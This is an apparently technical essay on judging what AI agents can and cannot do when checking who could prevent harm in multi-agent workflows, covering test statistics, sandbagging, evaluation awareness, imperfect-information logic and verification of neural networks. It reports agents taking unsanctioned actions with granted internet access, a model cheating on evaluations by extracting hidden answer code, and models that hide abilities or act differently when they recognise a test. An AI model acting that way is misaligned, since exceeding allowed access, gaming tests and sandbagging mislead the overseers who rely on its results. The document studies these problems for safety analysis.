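None of the agents broke out of their test environment. They used access that AISI had given them, so a list of permissions would have included "internet access". The staff did not foresee what an agent could build out of it. One agent also left accounts and materials online that later agents found and used, so what one agent can do may depend on what another leaves behind. (The attack on Hugging Face in the same month raises the larger question of agents that work together.)

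A designer might want to shorten the list by arguing that the agent isn't skilled enough to take some of the actions on it. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, used this kind of capability argument in its report on OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, where it extrapolated capability trends to set an upper bound on the risk from further development. Its earlier assessment of GPT-5 had found that incremental development was very unlikely to produce dangerous capabilities unless the trend broke dramatically.

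That is a reasonable way to forecast risk, but the conclusion can go out of date. AISI had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models, and admits it did not revisit this judgement quickly enough as models improved. An upper bound based on what the agent can access still holds when the model improves, as long as someone enforces the access restrictions.

### What a clean test record proves

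A shorter series of tests could have missed the behaviour that AISI found. Across the pooled tests, 10 of 122 runs, or about 8.2%, contained an unsanctioned action. At that rate, a designer who stopped after 20 independent runs would have about an 18% chance (0.918²⁰) of seeing no unsanctioned action. It takes 36 runs to bring that chance below 5%.

Even if the agent had misbehaved in none of the 122 runs, its true rate of misbehavior could still be substantial. The usual 95% upper limit is the rate p at which 122 runs without misbehavior would occur only 5% of the time. Solving (1 − p)¹²² = 0.05 gives p ≈ 2.4%. An agent that misbehaved at that rate while handling 1,000 requests a day would do so about 24 times a day.

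The pooled rate also hides large differences between models. AISI attributes 17 of the 19 actions to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and the remaining two to a single run of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The other nine affected runs were of Mythos 5.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Rate | Chance that 20 independent runs show none |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% | About 1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2.9% | About 56% |
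| The other five models together | 44 | 0 | 0% observed, with a 95% upper limit of 6.6% | Cannot be calculated from zero cases |
| All seven | 122 | 10 | 8.2% | About 18% |

Twenty runs would almost certainly have exposed Mythos 5, but would more likely than not have missed the behaviour in GPT-5.6 Sol.

These calculations assume independent runs, but AISI's runs were not independent because some agents reused what others had left behind. Related runs usually provide less information than the same number of independent ones, so the true upper limits are probably higher. The rates also apply only to AISI's conditions. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that it could not solve the challenge within the rules. AISI doesn't think this fully explains the behaviour, since some agents acted the same way with correct instructions.

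R approved all 20 fake invoices, which leaves a 95% upper limit of about 14% on how often it rejects them. The tests show that R is a poor safeguard under the standard prompt, but they don't justify removing reject from its upper bound.

### Getting a lower bound from repeated success

The same arithmetic applies to successes. If R had rejected all 20 fake invoices, the designer could be 95% confident that it rejects at least 86% of invoices like those. With six rejections out of six, that figure would be only 61%. Showing 99% reliability at the same confidence takes 299 successes in a row.

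METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, which measures the length of tasks that AI agents can complete, uses six runs per task. Stopping at six is reasonable because METR combines results from over a hundred tasks to estimate an agent's general level. A responsibility check needs to know about one particular action, and general results can be a poor guide to that. On tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and 3 hours, METR found that a GPT-5 agent always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Similarly, R might catch every invoice without an order number and miss every one with a forged letterhead. The designer could then credit R only with rejecting invoices that lack an order number.

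The agent must also have succeeded in its tests without cheating. METR (2026) tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's ability on software tasks and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same basic agent setup. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. Its measured ability depended heavily on how METR treated cheating attempts. If R got its test results from an answer key in the test folder, it would reject every fake invoice in the tests but might approve every fake invoice in production.

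This error is worse than leaving a real action out, because it can produce a false proof that there is no void.

### How reliable an action has to be

A game model either includes an action or leaves it out, but a test gives a success rate, so someone has to choose how high the rate must be for an action to count. METR's *time horizons* show how much this choice matters. METR estimates each task's length, meaning how long it takes a human expert, then runs the AI agent on the tasks and fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from task length. The 50% and 80% horizons are the task lengths at which the predicted chance of success is 50% and 80%.

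In May 2026, METR reported a 50% time horizon of at least 16 hours for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, but warned that its tasks could not reliably measure anything longer. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* gives an 80% horizon of only 4 hours. So Mythos Preview can do an 8-hour software task if a 50% chance of success is enough, but not if the bar is 80%.

Newer models can complete tasks that take people longer. METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), presents evidence from its evaluations of public models. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a work week.

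Neither threshold is high enough for a safeguard. If R catches 80% of fake invoices, one in five gets past it, but listing "catch the fake" as an action in the model implies that R never fails. If preventing a harm takes three independent steps that each work 80% of the time, the plan works only 51% of the time. METR doesn't report a 99% horizon because measuring one would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could change the result a lot.

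The horizons themselves are also rough:

- Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives Claude Opus 4.6 a 50% horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours.
- ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, finds that a systematic error in the human times, as large as the spread between people, would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.
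- Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyses 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. Difficulty for AI hardly rises between tasks of 2 and 30 human minutes, and rises steadily after that, so human time is an uneven guide to what an agent can do.

Success on test tasks may not carry over to real work either. METR says its tasks are much "cleaner" than real jobs, with clear instructions and automatic scoring. Naam uses data from inside two AI companies to estimate the length of real research tasks that AI completes 80% of the time. The estimate is around 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, even after adjusting in the AI's favour for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools.

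An agent's success also depends on the kind of work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* puts its agents' success rate at 79% for monitoring training runs but only 25% for writing code that serves models to users. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) relays a report that models remain weaker on tasks that need judgement. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the results useful. Checking an invoice is a much narrower job but still involves judgement, so a long horizon on software tasks is not enough to credit R with it, and the designer has to test R on invoices.

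The designer can include an unreliable action without overstating it. R can certainly *try* to catch a fake invoice, and the attempt ends in either rejection (q4) or approval (q2). The designer can record the attempt as a must move to the pair of states, as de Alfaro and colleagues do. R alone then can't guarantee that the money stays in the account, but R and E together can if E can certainly stop a payment that R has let through.

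The required success rate should be far lower for agents outside the coalition. If D bypasses review once in a thousand attempts, the bypass belongs in D's upper bound. Requiring the same success rate for all agents would repeat the earlier mistake of using one kind of bound for everyone.

### Why a failed test may not show inability

An agent can fail at something it is able to do because the test was badly set up. To reduce this risk, METR tries each model on a small set of practice tasks. It uses these to choose a suitable *scaffold*, the software that gives the model tools and runs it step by step, and to fix failures unrelated to ability. After the main runs, it checks whether the model's text allowance was large enough.

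A model can be much more capable when it reasons in writing before it answers. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* tests Astra without this step and puts its 50% horizon at probably 15 to 40 minutes. That is far below the work week reported for the same model, but the two figures come from different sets of tasks, so we can't attribute the whole gap to written reasoning. If the designer tests R without written reasoning but deploys it with reasoning on, R may be able to do things in production that it never did in the tests.

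A model might also fail on purpose, which evaluators call *sandbagging*. The blogger thezvi, in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, lists it among the worries about a later version of Astra. This is weak evidence that the model sandbags, because it is a reviewer's impression rather than an experimental result. But a designer can guard against sandbagging without knowing whether the model does it.

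Sandbagging can't add false actions to a lower bound, because an agent can't genuinely succeed at an action it is unable to perform. But an agent that hides an ability can make an upper bound too small if the designer removes actions that the agent failed to perform. Suppose the bank still allowed small transfers, and D could split payments but never did so in tests. A designer who removed split from D's upper bound would wrongly conclude that a reliable reviewer could prevent every wrong payment. Blocking small transfers avoids this error even if D is hiding the ability to split payments.

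Sandbagging can also create a false responsibility void. If R could reject fake invoices but deliberately doesn't, R is the agent an investigator would want to identify. A designer who mistakes R's failures for inability would conclude that nobody could have prevented the payment.

### Strategies simple enough to follow

Even if R reliably has every action it needs, a successful strategy may be too complicated for it to use. Ordinary ATL counts strategies of any complexity, while *natural strategic ability* counts only those up to a chosen level of complexity. *A Neuro-Symbolic Approach to Strategy Synthesis for Strategic Logics* (Aruta, Malvone and colleagues, 2026) represents such a strategy as an ordered list of rules. Each rule has a condition and an action, and the agent follows the first rule whose condition holds. The last condition is always true, so the agent always has an action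 to take.

Suppose every fake invoice either lacks a matching order or names a new bank account, and no genuine invoice does either. R could follow this list:

1. If there is no matching order, reject.
2. If the bank account is new, reject.
3. Otherwise, approve.

The complexity of a strategy is the total size of its conditions. If each condition counts as one symbol, the list here has complexity 3. "Always reject" has complexity 1 and also prevents every wrong payment, but it rejects every genuine invoice too. If the property also requires R to approve genuine invoices, R has the ability with a complexity bound of 3 but not with a bound of 1 or 2.

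The formula ⟨⟨Γ⟩⟩≤k φ means that coalition Γ has a strategy of total complexity at most k that ensures φ. Agents outside the coalition face no such limit, which makes the formula suitable for proving that there is no responsibility void. Raising k can give a coalition new abilities but never removes any. A false formula therefore doesn't prove a void in the ordinary sense, because a strategy more complex than k might still ensure φ.

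For memoryless strategies and a fixed k, the check takes polynomial time in the size of the model. If k is part of the input, the problem is Δ₂ᴾ-complete, and with strategies that use the past it is in PSPACE. The check is difficult because there can be many candidate strategies. Aruta and colleagues bound their number by (p + b)^(k²) × a^k, up to a constant factor, for p basic propositions, b logical connectives and a actions. With two propositions, three connectives and two actions, the formula gives 10 candidates for k = 1, about 16 million for k = 3 and 2.4 trillion for k = 4.

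Aruta and colleagues have a language model propose strategies and a model checker verify them. This method reached 92% accuracy on their set of 4,211 problems. A wrong proposal can't produce a false claim of ability, because the checker rejects it. But if the language model finds no strategy, one may still exist.

The limit k is meant to reflect what people can easily understand and carry out, and there is no obvious reason why it should match what a language model finds hard. R might follow a list of 50 rules perfectly but misapply a short list that contains an ambiguous word, so the designer would have to test R on the actual rules. R must also be able to recognise each condition. If R can't tell a new bank account from an old one, it can't follow rule 2, however simple the rule is.

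## What a learned agent can tell apart

A reviewer can't act on a difference it doesn't notice. The game model represents this limit with the indistinguishability relation, which links states that look the same to an agent. For a learned agent, the designer has to estimate this relation, and can mistakenly link states the agent can tell apart or fail to link states it can't.

If the relation is too fine, the agent can tell more states apart in the model than in reality. The model then contains strategies that the agent lacks, such as "reject the fakes and approve the rest" for a reviewer that can't spot a fake. As a result, the check may report that the agent can prevent a harm when it can't. If the relation is too coarse, the model leaves out strategies that the agent has, and the check may report a responsibility void that doesn't exist.

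The remedy is the same as for actions. The designer gives a coalition's members the coarsest relation that fits the evidence to prove that they *can* preclude a harm, and the finest to prove that they *cannot*. The finest possible relation is perfect information, where members can tell all states apart. *Fixpoint Approximation* uses this as a quick first test, because a coalition that fails with perfect information will also fail with less. Agents outside the coalition need no such bounds because, as He and colleagues point out, ATL lets them take any available action, so what they can observe doesn't affect the result.

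### When E can't tell a wrong payment from a right one

Suppose the firm has established that the executor E can pay or stop a payment with certainty. E sees only an amount, a payee and R's approval, so it cannot tell a wrong payment from a right one. If the only harm is a wrong payment, E can avoid it by stopping every payment. But the firm has bills to pay, so suppose that withholding a right payment also counts as harm.

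E has two uniform strategies at q2, "always pay" and "always stop". On the objective reading, a strategy only has to succeed from the actual state, so E can preclude the harm in both cases. "Always stop" succeeds if the payment is wrong, and "always pay" succeeds if it is right. On the subjective reading, a strategy has to succeed from every state that looks the same to E as the actual one. E has no such strategy, because each one fails for one of the payments.

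Under the subjective reading, as *Bisimulations for Verifying Strategic Abilities* (2022) defines it, a coalition's joint strategy must succeed from every state that at least one member can't distinguish from the actual one.

The table adds R, on the assumption that R can tell wrong requests from right ones and can reject or approve either.

| Who, and from where | Actual request | Objective reading | Subjective reading |
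|---|---|---|---|
| E from q2 | Wrong | Can preclude harm (always stop) | Cannot |
| E from q2 | Right | Can preclude harm (always pay) | Cannot |
| R from q1 | Wrong | Can preclude harm (reject) | Can preclude harm (reject) |
| R from q1 | Right | Cannot, because E may stop | Cannot, because E may stop |
| R and E from q1 | Either | Can preclude harm | Can preclude harm |

When R and E work together, R sorts the requests and E pays whatever R approves. Suppose E stops a right payment. On the objective reading, E is responsible because it could have paid. On the subjective reading, no single agent could have guaranteed the payment, so no single agent is responsible (a void), although R and E are responsible as a pair. The subjective reading is more useful to a designer because it shows that E lacks information. If E also saw the matching purchase order and could use it, E alone could prevent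 both harms from q2.

Coalitions have a third, stricter reading, the common-knowledge version that Belardinelli and colleagues define in their paper on comparing games under imperfect information. If R can't distinguish the actual state from a second state, and E can't distinguish the second from a third, the strategy must also succeed from the third, and so on along any such chain. This reading suits agents that have to settle on a joint plan without talking, since each must be sure that the others will pick the same plan.

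A designer can check the subjective reading with a tool that supports only the objective one. *The Complexity of Synthesizing Uniform Strategies* (2013) describes the method, which adds an artificial start state from which an opponent can move to any state that the agent can't distinguish from the real start state. Computational complexity is also no reason to avoid the subjective reading, since He and colleagues put both readings in the same complexity class for full ATL. The subjective reading is harder only for abilities that take a single step.

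### What is in the context, what the model represents and what it acts on

A language model computes its output probabilities from its full input, which includes the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions), the conversation so far and every tool result. Identical inputs therefore give identical probabilities, apart from small rounding differences in the hardware. If a right and a wrong payment give E exactly the same input, E can't tell them apart, however capable the model is. The designer has to account for what E could look up, because a tool that retrieves purchase orders would make the inputs differ.

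The *designer* may treat inputs as the same even though R responds to them differently. No finite model has a separate state for every possible invoice, so the designer puts thousands of them into one state called "fake invoice submitted". R might reject one of these and approve another because of a polite cover note. This sensitivity gives R no useful extra strategy, since politeness doesn't reveal which invoices are fake, but it can stop R from carrying out a strategy it appears to have. For example, "reject everything in this group" is uniform, but R can't do it if the cover note sways it. The designer therefore has to vary the wording in the tests. If some fakes get through, the designer should model R's action as an *attempt* to reject that may end in approval.

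A new bank account number may be in R's context without R's internal activations (the numbers that the network computes on the way to its answer) representing the account as new. Even if they do, R may not act on this by rejecting the invoice. The context sets the finest relation that R could have, so it belongs in the refutation model. The proof model should include only distinctions that R reliably acts on.

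### Agents that recognise a test

The best-studied distinction of this kind is between a test and real use. *Evaluation awareness* is a model's recognition that someone is testing it.

Researchers usually measure evaluation awareness by counting how often a model mentions it, but recent results show that this count may reveal little. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites AISI's comparison of two Anthropic models. When AISI asked after an interaction, Claude Opus 4.6 identified 45.5% of evaluation contexts, up from 12.5% for Opus 4.5. But the rate of unprompted mentions fell from 11.0% to 2.3%. A designer who relied on unprompted mentions would have concluded that the newer model was less aware of tests.

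Activations don't match the remarks well either. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers, on the activations of six open-weight models. At each model's best layer, the probe separated test prompts from real user conversations with an AUROC above 0.7, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. But at least 93.9% of each model's answers contained no sign of awareness, and the correlation between the probe's score and what the model wrote never exceeded 0.19. When the researchers pushed the activations towards the "test" side, the models they steered mentioned tests more, so the representation can influence behaviour even though it rarely shows in the answers.

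Donnelly and colleagues tried to find out whether a model recognised a particular prompt as a test. They trained the open-weight model Qwen3.5-27B to put the symbol § in its answer whenever it believed it was being tested, and to leave any such thoughts out of its written reasoning. They used the symbol to label each prompt, then varied the system prompt to see how much this changed the model's belief.

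| Type of prompt | Answers with § under the basic system prompt | Answers with § after adding a statement that this is an evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Exam questions (MMLU) | 99.7% | 99.9% |
| Harmful requests (HarmBench) | 5.0% | 94.3% |
| Real user conversations (WildChat) | 14.8% | 62.1% |
| Harmful tasks for agents with tools (AgentHarm) | 0.0% | 6.3% |

For harmful requests, one added statement nearly reversed the behaviour. A game model that groups prompts only by the user's request would not capture this change. The rates come from a specially trained model, so they don't measure how often ordinary models change their behaviour.

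The team also tried to predict the symbol from the activations alone, using ten linear probes, 22 readouts from a technique that translates activations into words, and a second model trained to answer questions about activations. None of these existing methods worked reliably, so a designer can't yet determine an agent's indistinguishability relation from its activations, even for a distinction that rests on fairly obvious cues.

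A model can recognise a test without changing its behaviour. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study of reasoning models that found little effect on behaviour, and another that found that recognising a test and acting on that recognition are separate abilities. But according to Donnelly and colleagues, Schoen and colleagues found in 2025 that adding or removing test-aware reasoning changed how often models took covert actions. The effect probably depends on the model and the task. Heidari and colleagues mention an evaluator that declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model talked about being tested so often.

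In a responsibility check, evaluation awareness leads to a modelling error. The designer's model has one state for "fake invoice submitted", whether the invoice comes from a test set or a client. If R can tell test invoices from client invoices, the model needs two states, and the tests provide evidence about only the test state. Suppose instead that R recognises only half the test invoices as tests and takes all other invoices, including every client invoice, to be real. If it rejects all the fakes it recognises as tests but only 60% of those it takes to be real, it will reject 80% of fake invoices in testing and 60% in production.

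This is an exception to the rule that a coarse relation is the cautious choice. Merging two states removes strategies from the model, but here it also lets the designer apply evidence from one state to the other, and so credit R with an action it has shown only in tests.

The firm can partly solve this problem by recording the full inputs that R receives in production and replaying them exactly. R then has no cue that could reveal the test, so its output distribution must be the same as in production. This works well for R, which makes one decision per invoice, but the firm needs enough recorded invoices that it now knows to be fake. Exact replay is much harder for an agent that takes many steps, because a simulated bank would have to reply exactly as the real one does.

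### Memory

An agent that remembers the past can tell apart two states that look the same now but have different histories. *Towards the Verification of Strategic Properties in Multi-Agent Systems with Imperfect Information* (Ferrando and Malvone, 2021) gives the example of a Mars rover that must drive to a rock, photograph it and drive back. After taking the photograph, the rover is in the same state as when it arrived. A memoryless strategy allows only one action in that state, so the rover either keeps taking photographs or leaves without one. With memory, it can photograph the rock the first time it is in that state and leave the second time.

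E has the same problem if a client sends a genuine invoice twice. It pays both copies or neither unless it has memory, which lets it pay the first and stop the duplicate.

Language-model agents fall somewhere in between. The transcript serves as memory while it stays in the context, but the agent loses it when the context fills up or a new session starts. Modeling E with memory it lacks is the same kind of mistake as giving it a relation that is too fine. A proof that a coalition can succeed from the start of a run with memoryless strategies still holds if its members have memory, since they can ignore it, but a proof that the coalition fails may not hold, since memory could help them succeed.

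The designer might therefore prefer to check strategies with *perfect recall*, which can depend on everything the agent has observed. But model checking ATL with imperfect information and perfect recall is undecidable, meaning that no program can give the right answer for every finite model and formula. Researchers knew this result only from a personal communication until Dima and Tiplea gave a formal proof in *Model-checking ATL under Imperfect Information and Perfect Recall Semantics is Undecidable* (2011). They translate the question of whether a Turing machine (an idealised computer) runs forever into a question about a coalition's abilities. A program that could always answer the question about coalitions could therefore also determine whether any Turing machine runs forever, which no program can do.

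Some cases remain decidable. Belardinelli, Ferrando and Malvone cite an exponential-time result for coalitions of one agent, so undecidability doesn't rule out a check for voids among single agents. *Resource Logics with a Diminishing Resource* (2018) notes that the problem is also decidable if strategies have a bounded size. A language model's maximum context length bounds its memory, but there are far too many possible transcripts for this to help in practice.

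### Approximating with perfect information

The 2022 framework of Belardinelli, Ferrando and Malvone avoids the problem by checking a simpler game in which the coalition has perfect information. Their running example has two trains and a controller at a junction. All three choose left or right, and a train can cross only if its choice matches the controller's. The controller can then carry out the crossing or ask for new choices. The question is whether train 1 and the controller can ensure that they both choose left and then complete a crossing before everyone has to choose again.

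Train 1 can't see what train 2 chose, and when only one train matched, the controller can't always tell which. Four states matter here:

- s1: both trains match on the left.
- s2: only train 1 matches on the left.
- s3: only train 1 matches on the right.
- s4: both trains match on the right.

Train 1 confuses s1 with s2, and s3 with s4. The controller confuses s2 with s3. The method then works as follows:

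1. **Merge.** Choose the coalition, and merge all states that a chain of its members' confusions connects. Here s1 to s4 become one state. Any strategy on the merged states is automatically uniform.
2. **Mark the transitions.** A joint action gives a *must* transition to another merged state if it leads there from every original state in the group, and a *may* transition if it leads there from at least one.
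3. **Mark the labels.** A label is true if it holds throughout the group, false if it holds nowhere in it, and otherwise unknown. "Train 1 matches on the left" holds in s1 and s2 but not in s3 and s4, so it is unknown.
4. **Check.** Run the usual three-valued check on the merged model. With perfect information, this takes polynomial time for ATL. Here the verdict is unknown.
5. **Find the cause.** Build an automaton that accepts exactly the runs on which the property is unknown, and use it to trace the problem to a state and a label. This step comes from Belardinelli and Malvone, in *A Three-valued Approach to Strategic Abilities under Imperfect Information*. It finds the merged state and the label "train 1 matches on the left".
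6. **Split, if it is safe.** The controller confuses s2 with s3, but it chose left on the way to s2 and right on the way to s3. No single strategy can lead to both, so separating them gives the controller no extra power. Train 1 chose left on the way to both s1 and s2, so those stay together, as do s3 and s4.

After the split, the label is true in the first group and false in the second. The new check finds a strategy in which both choose left and the controller carries out the crossing.

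Belardinelli and colleagues use the objective reading and say the method needs only minor changes for the subjective one. Before any merged state is split, definite verdicts hold on both readings. A strategy that succeeds from a merged state works from every original state inside it, including all those the coalition's members consider possible. A coalition that fails on the objective reading also fails on the subjective one, which is stricter.

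The method is incomplete, as an example with E shows. From an added artificial start state, an outsider sends E either a wrong or a right payment that R has already approved. The correct answer is that E can't avoid both harms, but the method merges the two payments. If E sees only that it has paid or stopped, the method also merges the harmful and harmless results of each action, so the label "harm" becomes unknown. The method can't safely split these results because E took the same action to reach both, so it returns "unknown". Trying E's two strategies one at a time would have given the correct answer immediately.

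The experiments are encouraging for small systems. They used 7,000 models, generated by adding random states and transitions to the train example, and the running time grew roughly with the square of the number of states. Earlier tests used completely random models, but most of those needed no refinement, which made the method look too good.

They also compared it with a rival method that limits how far back agents remember. They used both methods to check whether voters in an election where a coercer may punish them could together avoid a specified pattern of punishment. Whenever both methods gave a definite answer, it was that the voters could not.

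| Voters | Steps the coercer waits | Perfect-information method | Limited-memory method, depending on the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 135 seconds | 3 to 18 seconds |
| 2 | 10 | 144 seconds | No answer within 2 hours |
| 3 | 6 | 3,508 seconds | 8 to 1,503 seconds |
| 3 | 10 | 3,915 seconds | No answer within 2 hours |

Waiting longer hardly affects the perfect-information method, but adding a third voter makes it about 26 times slower, so it may be too slow for workflows with dozens of agents. None of these runs needed splitting, so they provide little evidence of how well refinement scales. On the train example, the limited-memory method returned "unknown" where the perfect-information method found the answer, so it makes sense to try both.

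Ferrando and Malvone offer another incomplete method. It looks for parts of the model where the coalition has perfect information, solves those parts, and uses ordinary temporal logic for the rest. It should suit systems where agents are uncertain only at the beginning, such as the rover, which starts without knowing which of its components the mechanic checked but can then observe everything it needs.

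The perfect-information method handles one coalition per formula, which is enough for a responsibility check because each check concerns one coalition at a time. The method also takes the indistinguishability relation as given. For language-model agents, the designer should run it twice. The first run should treat two states as the same unless the agent has reliably acted on the difference in tests. The second should treat them as different whenever the agent's context could differ between them. The designer can safely use only a "can" result from the first run and a "cannot" result from the second.

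## Deriving a finite model from a neural network's weights

So far the designer has learned what an agent does mainly by testing it. A designer who also has the network's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) can analyze them directly. The weights determine the output for every possible input, so a program can work out what the network does over a whole range of inputs, including ones nobody tested.

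The procedure has four steps:

1. Divide the input space into finitely many regions, called *cells*.
2. Compute bounds on the network's outputs over each cell.
3. List every action that those bounds leave possible.
4. For each cell and action, compute where the system can go next, and note which cells that region overlaps.

The cells become the states of the game model, and step 4 gives its transitions.

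### A network with two outputs

Suppose a small network controls when a delivery robot crosses a road. Its input x measures the gap in the traffic, from 0 (no gap) to 1 (an empty road). The network's score for "go" is ReLU(2x − 1) and its score for "wait" is ReLU(1 − 2x). ReLU, a common building block of neural networks, leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into 0. The robot takes the action with the higher score. At x = 0.5 both scores are 0, and the software picks "wait".

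| Cell | Score for "go" | Score for "wait" | Possible actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| [0, 0.4] | 0 | 0.2 to 1 | Wait |
| [0.4, 0.6] | 0 to 0.2 | 0 to 0.2 | Either |
| [0.6, 1] | 0.2 to 1 | 0 | Go |

Suppose each wait widens the gap by 0.3, up to a maximum of 1, and "go" ends the run. Waiting in the first cell produces a gap between 0.3 and 0.7. That range overlaps all three cells, so the model needs a transition from the first cell to each of them. Waiting in the middle cell always leads to the third.

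The finite model contains every real run, but also some that can't happen. Because the first cell has a transition to itself, the robot in the model could wait forever. The real robot waits at most twice. Even if it starts at x = 0, it waits there and again at 0.3, then goes when it reaches 0.6.

### "Either" is not a choice

The robot waits when x is at most 0.5 and goes when x is above 0.5, so it has only one action at each value of x. The middle cell lists both actions, with the word "either", because it includes values from both ranges, and the designer cannot tell from the cell alone which action the robot will take.

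Treating both actions in a cell as the robot's choice gives false verdicts. Suppose a car hits the robot if the robot goes when the gap x is below 0.55. A check that treats the actions this way finds a strategy for avoiding the car, which is to wait in the middle cell and cross from the third. But at x = 0.52, in the middle cell, the real robot goes and the car hits it.

The coalition controls a real choice if the agent making it is a member, and the opponents control it otherwise. No agent controls the designer's uncertainty, so the safe rule is to resolve it against whatever the designer is trying to prove, no matter whose network it concerns. In the proof model, the uncertain outcome is resolved against the coalition, and in the refutation model it is resolved in the coalition's favor. The robot therefore has a single action in every cell, "run the network", and in the middle cell this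 action has two possible results, just as the reviewer R's attempts to catch a fake invoice could end in rejection or approval.

Smaller cells can remove uncertainty, but they would never remove a real choice. The useful places to cut are where the action changes (0.5) and where going becomes safe (0.55). The designer then works backwards to the points from which one wait leads to one of those borders, which are 0.2 and 0.25. This gives an exact model with five cells:

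| Gap at the start | What the robot does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.2 | Waits | Gap of 0.3 to 0.5 |
| Between 0.2 and 0.25 | Waits | Gap between 0.5 and 0.55 |
| 0.25 to 0.5 | Waits | Gap of 0.55 to 0.8 |
| Between 0.5 and 0.55 | Goes | Collision |
| 0.55 to 1 | Goes | Safe crossing |

The robot collides if it starts between 0.2 and 0.25 or between 0.5 and 0.55, which together make up a tenth of the range. A designer who tested it at 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1 would run eleven tests and see no collisions.

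Yan, Santos and colleagues (2022) describe a general form of this backward cutting in *Strategy Synthesis for Zero-Sum Neuro-Symbolic Concurrent Stochastic Games*. They start with regions on which the network gives a single output, then split each region until, for a given joint action, all its states lead to the same regions. Like the robot's software, their method needs a tie-breaking rule for inputs on a border.

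However, even an exact model isn't enough to establish who could have prevented the collision. The robot could have waited under the interface reading but not under the policy reading. The weights don't determine which reading is right, so the designer still has to decide which options to include in the model.

### Keeping the choice outside the network

*Verifying Strategic Abilities of Neural-symbolic Multi-agent Systems* (2020) makes each agent's options explicit. Akintunde, Botoeva and colleagues presented their tool as the first to verify strategic properties of multi-agent systems with neural components. In each agent, a neural network handles perception by turning the state of the environment into a *percept*. Ordinary program logic, called the protocol, then lists the actions available to the agent given that percept and its private state. The agent chooses from this list, while the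 network itself has no choices to make.

Their test case has two aircraft close to each other in altitude. Both carry VerticalCAS, a prototype collision avoidance system. Every second, the system takes the relative altitude, the two climb rates and the time until the aircraft are horizontally close, and issues one of nine advisories. The advisory and the current climb rate determine the accelerations the pilot can choose from. The system uses nine networks, one for each possible previous advisory, and each has seven hidden layers of 45 ReLU units.

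The logic is a bounded version of ATL, because the unbounded problem is undecidable for these systems. Its main formula, ⟨⟨Γ⟩⟩Xᵏφ, means that coalition Γ can bring about φ at step k. In the experiments, φ is "the aircraft are more than 100 feet apart vertically". The formula doesn't require φ to hold before step k, so for k = 5 it would be true even if the aircraft came too close at step 2 and had separated again by step 5. A responsibility check needs safety at every step, which the same logic can express by nesting, as in "safe now, and Γ can ensure that the next state is safe and that...".

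### From a network to a solver

Akintunde and colleagues translate the whole question into a mixed-integer linear program instead of dividing the input space into cells. Such a program is a list of linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. A solver then looks for values that satisfy all the constraints.

A ReLU bends at zero, so one linear equation can't describe it. The standard trick is to add a yes/no variable δ that says which side of the bend the input is on. For the robot's "go" score y = ReLU(2x − 1), with x between 0 and 1, these constraints are enough:

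- y ≥ 0
- y ≥ 2x − 1
- y ≤ δ
- y ≤ 2x − δ

The constraints force y to equal 2x − 1 when δ = 1 and 0 when δ = 0. To find out whether the robot ever waits in the cell [0.6, 1], the designer adds a second set of constraints for the "wait" score and requires that score to be at least as high as the "go" score. No values satisfy all the constraints, so the robot always chooses "go" in that cell.

An ability takes more work, because it involves a plan for one side and every possible reply from the other. To check that our pilot can make the aircraft safe at step k, the tool does the following:

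1. It negates the claim. The negation says that from some starting state, whatever our pilot does, the other pilot has replies that make step k unsafe.
2. For each of our pilot's actions, it creates a copy of the next state, with constraints for the networks and the physics.
3. For each copy, it adds yes/no variables for the other pilot's replies and requires exactly one of them to be 1.
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 until it reaches step k.
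5. It asks the solver for a solution. If there is none, the original claim holds from every starting state.

The tool can put everything into one large program or make a separate small program for each combination of replies. The small programs can run in parallel, but their number quickly becomes far too large as steps are added. With two actions per pilot, the paper's rules give 4 programs for one step, 64 for two, 16,384 for three and about a billion for four.

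The general problem is PSPACE-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as every problem a program can solve with polynomial memory. It is also in coNEXPTIME, so a program could confirm a correctly guessed counterexample in exponential time. No known algorithm avoids exponential time in the worst case.

The running times for the single large program show how uneven this can be. The columns give the other aircraft's starting altitude relative to ours, to within 2 feet.

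| Steps (one per second) | −30 feet | 10 feet | 50 feet | 90 feet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.04 s | 0.08 s | 0.05 s | 0.04 s |
| 2 | 0.53 s | 4.17 s | 0.16 s | 0.16 s |
| 3 | 303 s | 994 s | 0.67 s | 0.85 s |
| 4 | Over an hour | Over an hour | 3.20 s | 3.40 s |
| 5 | Over an hour | Over an hour | 9.63 s | 9.22 s |

For the start at −30 feet, solving the small programs one after another cut the three-step check to 59 seconds. But this method gave no answer within an hour for the other three starts at three steps, or for any start at four. The aircraft begin 25 seconds before they would lose horizontal separation, so the longest successful check covers only a fifth of the encounter.

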